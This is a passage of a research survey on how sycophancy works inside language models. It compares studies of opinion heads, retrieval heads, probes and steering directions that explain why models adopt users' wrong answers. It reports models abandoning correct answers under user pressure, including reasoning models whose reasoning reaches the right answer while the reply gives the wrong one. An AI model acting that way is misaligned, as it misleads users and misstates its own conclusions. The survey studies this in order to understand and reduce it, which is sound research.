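Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven open models with roughly 7 billion parameters each, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They placed a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before questions from MMLU, always naming a wrong option chosen at random. The models agreed with the user on 63.7% of questions on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates cover all questions, including those the models would have answered wrongly anyway, so they are not sycophancy rates in the sense used so far.

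Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and found no clear preference for any option in the first ten layers of Llama, with or without a user opinion. The two conditions separated between layers 16 and 19. The model came to prefer the correct answer when the user gave no opinion, but when the user gave one, it preferred the user's answer by about layer 19 and never strongly favored the correct one. This suggests that the opinion keeps the model from settling on the correct answer, rather than reversing a choice it has already made.

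They also describe a second stage, in which the full probability distributions with and without the opinion move far apart in the last layers. This may not be a separate stage, because predictions usually become more definite towards the output, so the same disagreement about the answer would produce a larger gap there.

In a patching experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced activations at one layer in each model. In Llama, this was layer 32, the last. Inserting the activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement to 47% in runs without an opinion. Activations this close to the output determine the answer to any question, so the experiment does not show where the opinion first takes effect.

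### Does the user's expertise matter?

Wang and colleagues also varied whether users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts. This changed the sycophancy rate by no more than 4.4% in any model. In Llama's last layer, the average activations for the three levels pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.997 (1 means an identical direction). Wang and colleagues concluded that models ignore expertise because they do not represent it. The similarity is weak evidence for this, since a small difference between activations can still affect an answer.

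Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from the United States medical licensing exam, followed by a hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." They attributed the same wrong hint to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Accuracy fell in all three models as the rank rose. The physician's hint lowered it to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma, while the first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

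The size of the drop is uncertain because Joswin and colleagues report a starting accuracy of roughly 60%, but describe the questions as ones the models answered correctly without a hint, which would make it 100%. The ordering by rank has wider support. In *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), an overlapping team tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions and found that endorsements from more expert sources misled them more.

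Llama 3.1 8B appears in both Wang's and Joswin's experiments, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. The prompts differed in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the opinion | The user | Another person |
| How the prompt conveys expertise | Self-described skill | Rank in the medical profession |
| Field of expertise | Often unrelated to the question | Medicine, like the question |
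| Place of the opinion | Before the question | After the answer options |

Joswin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the first three differences. The wording of the skill levels, given in a longer 2025 version of Wang and colleagues' paper, makes part of this explanation plausible. One beginner is "a Rookie in Professional Psychology", and one intermediate user is "a Practitioner in High-school Biology". These odd labels carry much less social weight than a medical licence. Joswin and colleagues add that Wang's team paired the labels with questions at random, so a junior in machine learning might give an opinion about biology, where there would be good reason to disregard that kind of expertise.

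The opinion being the user's own is a less convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested third-person versions of all three levels of expertise ("A professor of computer science... and they believe..."), and the activations again grouped by grammatical person, not by expertise. The models agreed more often with first-person opinions, by 13.6% on average.

The opinion's position in the prompt may also contribute. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving the same authority's claim from before the question to after it increased sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. This result does not show that the authority's rank matters more when the opinion comes late.

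Larger models do respond to how reliable a source appears. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, how often a source had been right before. The models adopted the source's wrong answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When a credible source and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which fits Wang's first-person result. Wang's finding therefore seems to be about weak, self-described credentials, and it does not establish that models are insensitive to authority.

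### The opinion arrives before the answer

Both Wang's and Joswin's logit-lens results show when a wrong answer becomes visible. They can't separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary work of choosing an option. Chen and colleagues designed three versions of each question to do this:

- The plain run has the question and four options, with no opinion. In their example, the correct answer is (D), helium.
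- In the deceptive run, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". Option B is hydrogen, and the model answers B.
- The label-swapped run has no opinion, but the letters of the two options change places while their texts stay where they are. Helium is now option B, and the model correctly answers B.

The answer changes from D to B in both altered runs, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. So components that matter in both runs probably help select answers in general, and those that matter only in the deceptive run probably carry the opinion.

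Chen and colleagues began with 2,476 MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering. They first tested whether the model answered each question correctly, both as written and after every swap of the correct option's letter or text with another option's. Of the questions that passed these tests, they kept those on which at least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer, which was 32.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A single opinion chosen at random would have changed fewer answers.

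They then patched the last token's residual stream, one layer at a time, from the plain run into each of the other two. In the label-swapped run, the normalized logit difference stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the deceptive run, it began to rise at about layer 12, but the logit lens still gave each of the four options about 25% through layer 16. So in Llama, the opinion has a causal effect at the last token from about layer 12, but the model starts retrieving an answer only at layer 17. The opinion also took effect before retrieval in Mistral-7B, where retrieval starts at layer 18, and in Gemma-2-9B, where it starts at layer 28.

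### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues next patched the output of each attention head separately. From layer 17 on, largely the same heads had strong effects in the deceptive and label-swapped runs (the correlation between effects in the two runs was 0.85). These answer retrieval heads seem to fetch whichever answer the model is about to give. Before layer 17, the correlation was 0.26, and some heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a strong effect only in the deceptive run.

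Linear probes supported the distinction between opinion heads and retrieval heads. In the deceptive run, probes on the opinion heads' output identified the user's wrong answer well but not the correct one. Probes on the retrieval heads' output identified the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run.

A few opinion heads account for most of the effect in Llama. Before patching, 100% of the selected questions led to the user's wrong answer. Replacing the outputs of Llama's four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run reduced this share to 13.5%. The effect was spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma, where patching the top ten reduced the share to 18.6% and 23.0%.

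Patching needs a matching run without the opinion, which a deployed chatbot would not have. Chen and colleagues therefore also ablated the heads, setting their outputs to zero. This is cruder because it also removes everything else a head does. Ablating a single head in Llama raised accuracy in the deceptive run by up to 44% and lowered accuracy in the plain run by at most 6%. Ablating a small set of heads removed most of the deference and left accuracy in the plain run almost unchanged. Ablating the best single head helped less in Mistral (16.0%) and Gemma (17.8%).

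The selection of questions favours this result, because the model began with every answer wrong in the deceptive run and every answer right in the plain run. Almost any disturbance could therefore raise accuracy in the deceptive run and lower it in the plain run. In Llama, the gain was much larger than the loss, which is better evidence that the heads have a specific role.

The opinion heads seem to carry a reference to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues recorded a head's output on one trivia question and inserted it while the model processed an unrelated question. Doing this with a retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely. Doing it with an opinion head had about a fifth of the effect. One would expect this if the opinion head's output meant something like "the option the user named", since the user named a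 different option in the second prompt.

Most of these heads already had an effect before Llama was trained as an assistant. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version, seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same. The top retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both versions, but the assistant's strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base version. These results fit the evidence that pretrained models already follow stated opinions, but they do not show whether fine-tuning on example answers or preference training strengthened the early heads.

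### Is the correct answer erased?

Joswin and colleagues instead interpret their results as the erasure of knowledge. They found that the hinted answer stayed ahead of the correct one from layer 17 onward in Llama and layer 28 onward in Gemma. Chen and colleagues found that the same two models start retrieving an answer at these layers, whether or not the user gives an opinion. These layers are therefore probably where any answer becomes visible, and the hint may have taken effect earlier.

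The case for erasure rests on probes that Joswin and colleagues trained on activations from prompts without a hint to identify the correct letter. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell to about 5% after the crossover, well below the 25% expected by chance. But without the hint, Gemma was about to give the correct letter on these questions, so the probes may have learned to detect its upcoming answer instead. They would then fail whenever it was about to give a different letter. Their failure doesn't rule out that the correct answer remains elsewhere in the network or in another form.

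Joswin and colleagues also tested whether a single direction could reproduce the hint's effect. For each question, they subtracted the activation without the hint from the activation with it, then added the difference to the run without the hint. This changed 63 to 82% of answers to the hinted option. Adding the average of these differences over all questions changed no more than 7%, about the same as adding a random vector. They conclude that simple vector edits cannot remove this kind of deference.

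That conclusion is probably too broad. They computed the differences at the layer where the answer appears, so each difference may largely represent a particular letter. Averaging over hints for A, B, C and D would cancel most of the letter information. A direction computed at an earlier layer, before the model has retrieved a letter, could still work. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, got their largest steering effects in the smaller Llama 2 model at layer 13 of 32.

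### Opinions in other forms, and pushback

A head that responds to "I believe the answer is (B)" might only be copying the letter B. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the patching on Llama with other kinds of prompts and compared the early heads' effects with those in the original format:

| Form of the user's message | Top ten heads shared | Correlation of head effects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a free-form trivia question | 8 | 0.85 |
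| Wrong option proposed after the model has answered | 8 | 0.73 |
| Wrong option described without using its words | 8 | 0.86 |
| Pushback | 4 | 0.27 |

The third test is the strongest evidence against simple copying. The user says the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", without naming hydrogen, and the same heads carry the opinion. Also, none of the top ten heads met the usual criteria for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

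The mechanism is at least partly different when the user pushes back without proposing another answer. Some heads that worked against an answer the user proposed helped to change the model's answer after this kind of pushback. Probes could still identify the original correct answer from the output of several of these heads. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer, which leads the model to choose another option.

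The probes show only that the heads carry the correct answer. The idea that the heads suppress it is inferred from the probe and patching results together. Measuring directly how each head changes the correct answer's logit would be more convincing. The pattern was similar in Mistral, but Gemma gave in to pushback on only 0.8% of questions, which left 12 usable examples, too few for a comparison.

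Separate heads for stated opinions and pushback would help explain why base models in Yao and colleagues' experiments followed stated opinions but mostly held their answers under pushback. If the heads are separate, removing the opinion heads may do little when a user merely expresses doubt. Genadi and colleagues reduced deference to pushback by steering attention heads, but the same edit may not work on stated opinions.

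### How persuasion redirects the retrieval heads

The opinion heads explain how an opinion reaches the last token, but not how it makes the model retrieve the wrong option. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied that step in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, using Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-4B. In their prompts, the user makes "the case for the answer I believe" with a short logical, emotional or credibility-based appeal, then lists the options. The appeals changed 34% to 63% of correct answers to wrong ones, although the system prompt told the models to put accuracy above agreeing with the user. Because the user gave an argument as well as a belief, this is not pure deference.

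One or two heads in each model had a far larger effect than most others. In Llama-3, restoring the output of head 24 in layer 17 to its value from the run without the appeal raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points. The next most influential head raised it by 12.00 points. Layer 17 is also where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins in Llama-3.1.

Sun, Kong and colleagues then restored only how much head 24 draws on each token, leaving the information it copies from each token as it was in the persuaded run. This recovered 42.10 of the 47.28 points. Under persuasion, the head still copies options accurately but picks the wrong one to copy.

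The choice of option depends largely on a single number. In a simplified version of the head's calculation, the attention score of option j is

score(j) = s × (u · rⱼ),

where rⱼ is the residual-stream vector at the end of option j, u is a fixed direction, and s is a positive number that is the same for every option. Suppose s is 2, and the correct and wrong options have values of 3 and 1 along u. Their scores are 6 and 2, and because attention grows exponentially with the score, the correct option gets about 55 times as much attention. If the appeal changes the values to 1.5 and 2.5, the scores become 3 and 5, and the wrong option gets about seven times as much.

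Directly changing the score along this direction also changed the answers. Sun, Kong and colleagues pushed each option in turn, so if the push had no effect, the model would select the pushed option 25% of the time. The share ranged from 56% in Llama to 90% in Qwen, while pushing along random directions left it at about 25%.

Earlier heads appear to set these values using information from the appeal. To test this, the researchers replaced the name of the wrong answer in the appeal with a phrase such as "a person" and kept only the versions that the model answered correctly. They then copied the outputs of eight earlier heads at the option tokens from these versions into the original runs. This closed between 26% (Qwen) and 63% (Gemma) of the gap in the correct answer's probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

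Head 24 responds to more than a repeated name. When Sun, Kong and colleagues replaced "Herodotus" with "the Father of History", and made similar changes elsewhere, the appeals still changed 33.6% of Llama's correct answers, down from 46.7%, and head 24 remained the most influential head.

Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion takes effect at the last token, where the model answers, while Sun, Kong and colleagues found that it takes effect at the options. Both are possible because an attention score depends on both the token that receives the information and the tokens that supply it. The order of the prompt probably affects which route the model uses. Sun's appeals came before the options, so the option tokens could take in information from them. In Chen's multi-round test, the opinion came after the options. A token can't receive information from later ones, so the opinion could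 affect the answer only through tokens after it, such as the last.

The retrieval heads are a poor target for removal because the model also relies on them when it is right to change its answer. Sun, Kong and colleagues tested this with questions that the model could answer from a short passage only if an extra sentence of evidence was included. In Llama, copying head 24's output from the run with the evidence into the run without it produced the correct answer in 44.6% of 500 cases. Editing the opinion heads, or the signal that redirects retrieval, is more likely to preserve this ability. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that some of the weights that contribute to deference also help the model accept useful corrections from reliable sources.

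All the experiments that locate these heads used small models (mostly 7 to 9 billion parameters) and factual questions with short answers. Even Chen's free-form test compared only the first token of each answer. A larger model could spread the opinion over many more heads, as Mistral and Gemma do compared with Llama.

Longer answers are also harder to analyze, because the user's opinion can influence the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Joswin and colleagues describe two different failures. In one, Gemma correctly worked out the urine values of a patient with untreated diabetes, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them. In the other, Qwen3 changed the diagnosis itself. Without a hint, it identified a baby's caramel-scented urine as a sign of maple syrup urine disease, but with the physician's hint, it attributed the smell to a different disorder that fitted the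 suggested treatment. The second error arises well before the final answer, so patching only the token just before that answer would not show where it began.

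## Does the model register that the user is wrong before it agrees?

Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model agrees, although it answers "Canberra" when nobody suggests otherwise. There are three main accounts of what happens inside the network. In blind agreement, nothing in the activations marks the user's claim as false. In an override, the activations mark the claim as false, but other parts of the network produce agreement. In overweighting, the model treats the claim as evidence about the answer, much like a textbook or a search result, and gives it too much weight.

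Bayes' rule shows how much weight a claim deserves:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × strength of the evidence.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and the user's answer 0.05, so the odds are 18 to 1 in favor of the correct answer. If the user is three times as likely to give their answer when it is right as when the model's answer is right, the odds should fall to 6 to 1, and the model should keep its answer. It should switch only if that ratio is more than 18. In natural logarithms, the original odds are the lead of 2.9 from the earlier example, and the user's claim should reduce that lead by only 1.1.

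An override and overweighting can occur together, because a network could carry a signal that the user's claim is false and still give the claim more weight than that signal. Evidence for one is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other.

### Heads that respond to false claims

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models register the user's error but override that signal when they agree. Pandey tested twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two kinds of prompt. In one, a user answers a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether an isolated statement is true or false. Both kinds had versions with correct and wrong answers, but they used different questions.

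Pandey then ranked the attention heads by how much their output depends on whether the answer is wrong:

importance = ‖W(v_wrong − v_correct)‖.

Here v_wrong and v_correct are a head's average outputs at the last token of the two versions, W is the matrix through which the head writes to the residual stream, and the bars denote the resulting vector's length. In a model with N heads, Pandey took the top √N for each kind of prompt and counted how many appeared on both lists. Two random lists would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 (87%) appeared on both, the highest share of any model tested. The lowest was 40%, in Phi-4, and the median was 67%.

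Some heads are active in almost any task, so two tasks could share heads without sharing a mechanism. To check this in Gemma-2-2B, Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with two others. The overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads when the new task involved judging correctness and fell to 5 of 15 when it did not. The connections between heads also had very similar causal effects in the two settings (a correlation of 0.993 across 275 connections).

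The overlap is less consistent when the ranking uses activation patching, which tests each head's effect on the answer. Gemma-2-2B still had 10 of its top 15 heads in common, but Llama-3.1-8B had only 3 of 15, down from 21 of 32 under the original ranking. A head's output can change a lot without affecting the answer much.

A more basic problem is that the ranking averages over all prompts, including those on which the model disagreed with the user. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of wrong claims, so the signal could come mainly from the prompts on which it disagreed. Qwen3-8B is better evidence because it agreed with every wrong claim in a held-out test, yet 25 of its top 34 heads still appeared on both lists. A linear probe trained on Qwen3-8B's activations for correct and wrong user claims also separated true from false isolated statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. This is hard to explain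 if nothing in the network marks the user's claim as false.

In five models, some of the same heads also ranked highly when Pandey compared agreement and disagreement on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they are not dedicated falsehood detectors. For these questions, their output pointed in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual errors.

### Removing the heads

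Pandey set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. Agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Zeroing these heads moved the logits towards agreement by 3.91, compared with 0.61 when zeroing other heads with output matrices of similar size. Pandey concludes that the shared heads control deference rather than knowledge.

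The unchanged accuracy shows that the edit did little general damage, but it also weakens the claim of a common mechanism. If the model relied on these heads to judge isolated statements, removing them should have made its judgements worse, so it must have another way to make them. The starting accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the heads help Gemma-2-2B resist a wrong user, but weaker evidence that the model uses them to detect errors.

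In Qwen3-8B, removing the shared heads had the opposite effect and lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Agreement started at 100% and could only fall, but removing other heads of similar size barely changed the logits, so the shared heads seem to support agreement in this model. Pandey also switched off every attention head in Phi-4 except one of the shared heads, and the model's rate of agreement with wrong users rose from 1% to 41%. A model with one working head is too abnormal to reveal much about ordinary deference, but this result also suggests that the shared heads do more than reduce agreement with false claims.

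The evidence that models need these heads is weakest at 70 billion parameters. Pandey replaced the output of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with average values, and agreement rose by only 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. The heads are about 1% of the total, and Pandey suggests that other parts of the network compensate for them. That is plausible, but the same explanation would fit almost any experiment in which removing heads had no clear effect.

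The newer Llama-3.3-70B showed a similarly small rise of 3 points. Pandey attributes this to the model's low starting rate of 3.5%, but a low rate leaves plenty of room to rise. Projecting out the direction that separates wrong from correct user claims raised agreement in the same model by 27 points. In both 70B models, patching activations from prompts with correct claims into the shared heads closed about 13% of the gap between the two conditions, while patching random heads had little effect. The heads can therefore influence agreement in large models, but there is no good evidence that these models depend on them to resist a wrong user. Pandey's logit-lens test showed a late override in two smaller models but not in Llama-3.1-70B.

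### Why removing other heads reduces deference

Removing the heads Pandey found usually increases deference, whereas Chen and colleagues reduced it by removing the opinion heads. The results are compatible because the two methods identify heads that carry different information. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry what the user believes. Pandey compared prompts containing wrong opinions with prompts containing correct ones. Since both contain an opinion, this comparison mainly picks out heads that carry whether the opinion is true.

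Suppose the user's opinion adds 3 to the model's tendency to agree, and a signal that the claim is false subtracts 4. The total is −1, so the model disagrees. Removing the falsehood signal raises the total to 3 and makes the model agree, while removing the opinion instead lowers it to −4 and makes the model disagree more firmly.

Two directions that share the name "sycophancy direction" represent nearly opposite things. Pandey's is the average activation for wrong user claims minus the average for correct ones, so ablating it removes information about whether the user is wrong. In Gemma-2-27B, this raised agreement with wrong claims from 10.5% to 100%. Panickssery and colleagues computed theirs from agreeing and disagreeing answers, and subtracting it made written answers less sycophantic.

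This explanation still needs a direct test. Both research teams studied versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, so a test could compare their lists of heads. The Qwen3-8B result suggests that the lists may overlap in some models, since a single head could carry both the user's opinion and a sign that it is wrong.

### Do deferential answers look false from the inside?

If a model gives an answer it still represents as wrong, a probe that detects falsehood should respond to it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained linear probes to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on one type generally worked on the others.

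To collect deferential answers, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, first alone and then with a user biography, such as "I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley", and the user's stated answer. They selected cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. They paired each with a case in which the model kept its original answer, using the same question and biography but a different stated answer. The truth probes barely distinguished the switched answers from the kept ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

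Probes trained on the deferential answers separated new examples almost perfectly, and a single probe trained on all the data worked well on every type. The activations therefore differ when the model defers, but mostly not along the directions that probes learn from ordinary statements. This difference may not represent falsehood, because the two cases in each pair also differ in which answer the user prefers.

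The probes transferred better in the base models than in the chat models. Probes trained on four of the five types of statement scored 0.74 on deferential answers in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that training as an assistant moves deferential answers away from other falsehoods in activation space, which might help explain why chat models defer more.

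Pandey's probes transferred better, and Pandey attributes this to method. On this view, a probe trained on whole activations picks up features specific to one task, while a difference in means isolates what the tasks have in common. But Pandey describes the probes behind the reported transfer scores as logistic regressions on the whole residual stream, which is also what Ying and colleagues used. A more likely reason is that the two experiments classify different things:

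| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe classifies | The user's claim | The model's answer |
| Activations come from | The end of the prompt | The answer itself |
| Cases compared | Wrong and correct claims | Answers switched to suit the user and answers kept |
| AUROC for transfer | 0.61 to 0.85, from user claims to isolated statements | About 0.55 to 0.62 in chat models, from ordinary statements to deferential answers |

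Both results can be right, because a model may register that a claim is false while reading it but not represent its own answer as false after adopting the claim. Overweighting would produce this pattern, since a model that has revised its answer would represent the new one as true. Blind agreement could also explain Ying and colleagues' result, but not Pandey's. The simplest version of an override, in which the model gives an answer that looks false by its usual internal standard, fits poorly with this pattern.

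*The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) also found only a weak signal in a related test. The researchers trained a truth probe on neutral questions about whether a claim is correct, then measured how far the probe's score fell when the model explained its view to a user who had confidently given a wrong answer. Among questions where the probe indicated that the model knew the right answer, the size of this drop predicted agreement with an AUROC of 0.74 in Gemma-2B, but only about 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Shiromani and colleagues caution that the score measures alignment with a learned direction and should not be taken as a belief in the philosophical sense.

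### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, so some overrides are visible without a probe. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged Qwen3-32B eight times in a row on each question and looked at the first reply in which it abandoned a correct answer. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the reasoning still reached the correct answer in about half of these cases. In one case, on a question about the location of tonsillar tissue, the user only asked, "Are you sure?" The model's reasoning again concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

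A second model, GPT-4o, found the same correct conclusion in 86 of 100 such pieces of reasoning, and no clear conclusion in 13. Li and colleagues also checked which letter the model would choose immediately after its reasoning. The letter was correct in 84% of cases, so the switch to the wrong answer seems to occur while the model writes its reply. This is the clearest evidence for an override, because the model states the correct answer before giving the wrong one.

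With separate reasoning turned off, the text before the answer supported the correct option in only 13 to 15% of first switches. Li and colleagues conclude that separate reasoning creates the mismatch between reasoning and answer. Judging by their figures, though, it seems mainly to prevent switches in which the reasoning doesn't support the correct answer. On the general-knowledge questions, separate reasoning lowered the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 30.1% to 12.0%. For every 100 initially correct answers, switches despite correct reasoning rose from about 4 to 6, while all other switches fell from about 26 to 6.

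In most of those other cases, the user's pressure changed the reasoning as well as the answer, which fits overweighting better than an override. The change can also be gradual. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained models to predict, from a language model's activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, how much more probable the correct answer was than the user's wrong one. The activations reflected how strongly the language model favoured the user's answer at each step. This fits all three accounts, since a growing preference for the user's answer could come from a weakening sense that the user is wrong or from a growing tendency to agree.

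### The user as one source among others

The first evidence for overweighting is that models also defer to sources other than the user, which a tendency to please the user would not explain. A credible source can even sway them more than the user does. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues found that a wrong answer from a lookup tool was particularly persuasive. Most of the models followed it almost as often when the user reported the tool's answer as when the tool returned it directly, so the apparent quality of the evidence seems to matter more than who delivers it.

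They also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models had not ignored this information, because they answered questions about it and, in a separate task, had to use it to earn points.

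This is evidence against the model strategically flattering whoever is watching. It doesn't rule out a trained habit of agreement that persists when there is nobody to please. The prompts in both conditions also included a statement that only factual correctness would affect the model's score, which may have reduced any difference between the conditions.

Models that defer less to users also tend to accept less help from reliable sources. For half the questions in this comparison, the model's initial answer was wrong and the user or source gave the correct one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a reliable source's answer 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5's rates were 78% and 98%. Opus may simply be more confident in its initial answers, but system prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy also lowered both rates within the same model. The two drops were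 closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for two open ones).

If models treat claims as evidence, they should also defer more often when they are less certain of their own answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models gave up their answer 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more often when they were uncertain than when they were certain, depending on the question set. GPT-5.4 also yielded more often to plausible wrong suggestions than to random ones. Blind agreement could explain the uncertain cases too, because a model that lacks the answer can't register that the user is wrong, but it doesn't explain well why models defer on questions where they are certain.

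Even when a model treats a claim as evidence, it may not weigh the evidence well. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' probability estimates with those given by Bayes' rule. Pressure from the user increased the error when a model was already moving too far towards a claim, but usually reduced it when the model would otherwise have moved too little. A change towards the user's view is therefore not always a mistake, even if the model makes it for a bad reason.

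### Do deference and useful updating share a mechanism?

Shapira and colleagues then looked for common machinery in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Instead of attention heads, they studied individual weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. They estimated how much removing a weight w would suppress deference as

score(w) = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the model's loss on a deferential answer, which is higher when the answer is less probable. The derivative gives the change in loss for a small change in w, and setting w to zero changes it by −w. A high score therefore means that removing the weight should make deferential answers less likely.

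The researchers set 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero, excluding those most important for answering neutral questions and following ordinary instructions. The examples used to choose the weights contained no claims from outside sources. In Llama, the share of answers that changed under the user's influence fell from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with familiar wording. The share stayed at 57.4% when they instead removed random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network.

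The edit also made both models less responsive to reliable sources, including when the source was right and the model's first answer was wrong. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it named:

| Model and claim | Before the edit | After the edit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong claim from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama, correct claim from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
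| Qwen, wrong claim from the user | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen, correct claim from a reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In a second test, Shapira and colleagues chose 1,000 weights again, this time using only claims from reliable sources. In Llama, 39% of these weights were among those chosen for deference to users, and in Qwen 30%. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of deference, the overlap was 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. When they chose weights for ordinary factual recall, it was about 1%. Deference to users and updating on reliable sources therefore use some of the same weights, but many of the weights appear to differ.

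The weights common to both selections may have little to do with weighing evidence. "I believe the answer is B" and "A professor says the answer is B" both require the network to identify option B and carry it forward to the answer. Weights that do this would appear in both selections even if other weights determined how much to trust each speaker. The selection also did nothing to protect useful updating, so the decline in useful updating does not show that it is inseparable from deference. In Qwen, deference fell by a larger proportion than useful updating, which suggests that a more selective edit might be possible.

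These results favour overweighting over a simple desire for approval, but they do not rule out an override. The network could register that a claim is false and override that signal whether the claim comes from a user, a professor or a textbook. Researchers could test this by applying Pandey's probe only to prompts where the model accepts the false claim, and comparing the falsehood signal for a user's claim with the signal for the same claim from a textbook. If the signal were equally strong in both cases, overriding it would be part of how models accept claims in general. If it weakened only for the textbook, the textbook would be changing how the model internally represents the claim, while the model would be agreeing with the user despite still registering the claim as false.

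## Is there one deference direction or several?

The directions computed by Pandey and by Panickssery and colleagues share a name but have nearly opposite meanings, so a network may not have a single direction for deference. If it did, developers could remove that direction once and expect every form of deference to weaken. Several directions would each need a separate edit and test. Removing a direction for flattery might make a model sound less sycophantic while it still accepts users' errors. Ye and colleagues warn that fixes for one form of sycophancy may not transfer to others.

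### False agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate directions for praise and for two kinds of agreement. They sorted replies by whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | False agreement |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

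They built nine datasets. One has 8,000 arithmetic examples, and the other eight have about 4,000 simple statements each, on topics such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. In each example, the user states a right or wrong answer, and a templated reply agrees or disagrees. Some replies also contain praise, such as "That was such an insightful question". The user claims to be a mathematics professor, so calling them brilliant for working out 18 − 12 can only be flattery.

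For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference in means at the end of the reply in each of nine datasets, then extracted the main direction the nine results shared. They compared these directions across behaviours by cosine similarity. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25, nearly a right angle, then rose moderately after layer 35. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both others throughout. Four other models, including Llama-3.3-70B, showed the same pattern.

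The early layers therefore seem to register only whether the reply agrees. In layers 5 to 20, a classifier based on these directions mistook just 38 of 20,000 agreeing replies for disagreement, but was little better than chance at telling false agreement from genuine agreement. In layers 65 to 80, it correctly identified 93% of the false agreements and 94% of the genuine ones. (Vennemeyer and colleagues attribute these results to Qwen3-30B, but that model has only 48 layers, so the later figures probably come from Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80.)

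### Can steering change one behaviour at a time?

Two directions can be different without having different effects on what the model writes. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered along each direction and measured selectivity, which is

selectivity = |change in the target behaviour| / |largest change in another behaviour|.

They set a minimum of 0.01 for the denominator, to keep the ratio from exploding when the other behaviours hardly change, and averaged the ratio over layers:

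| Model | False agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
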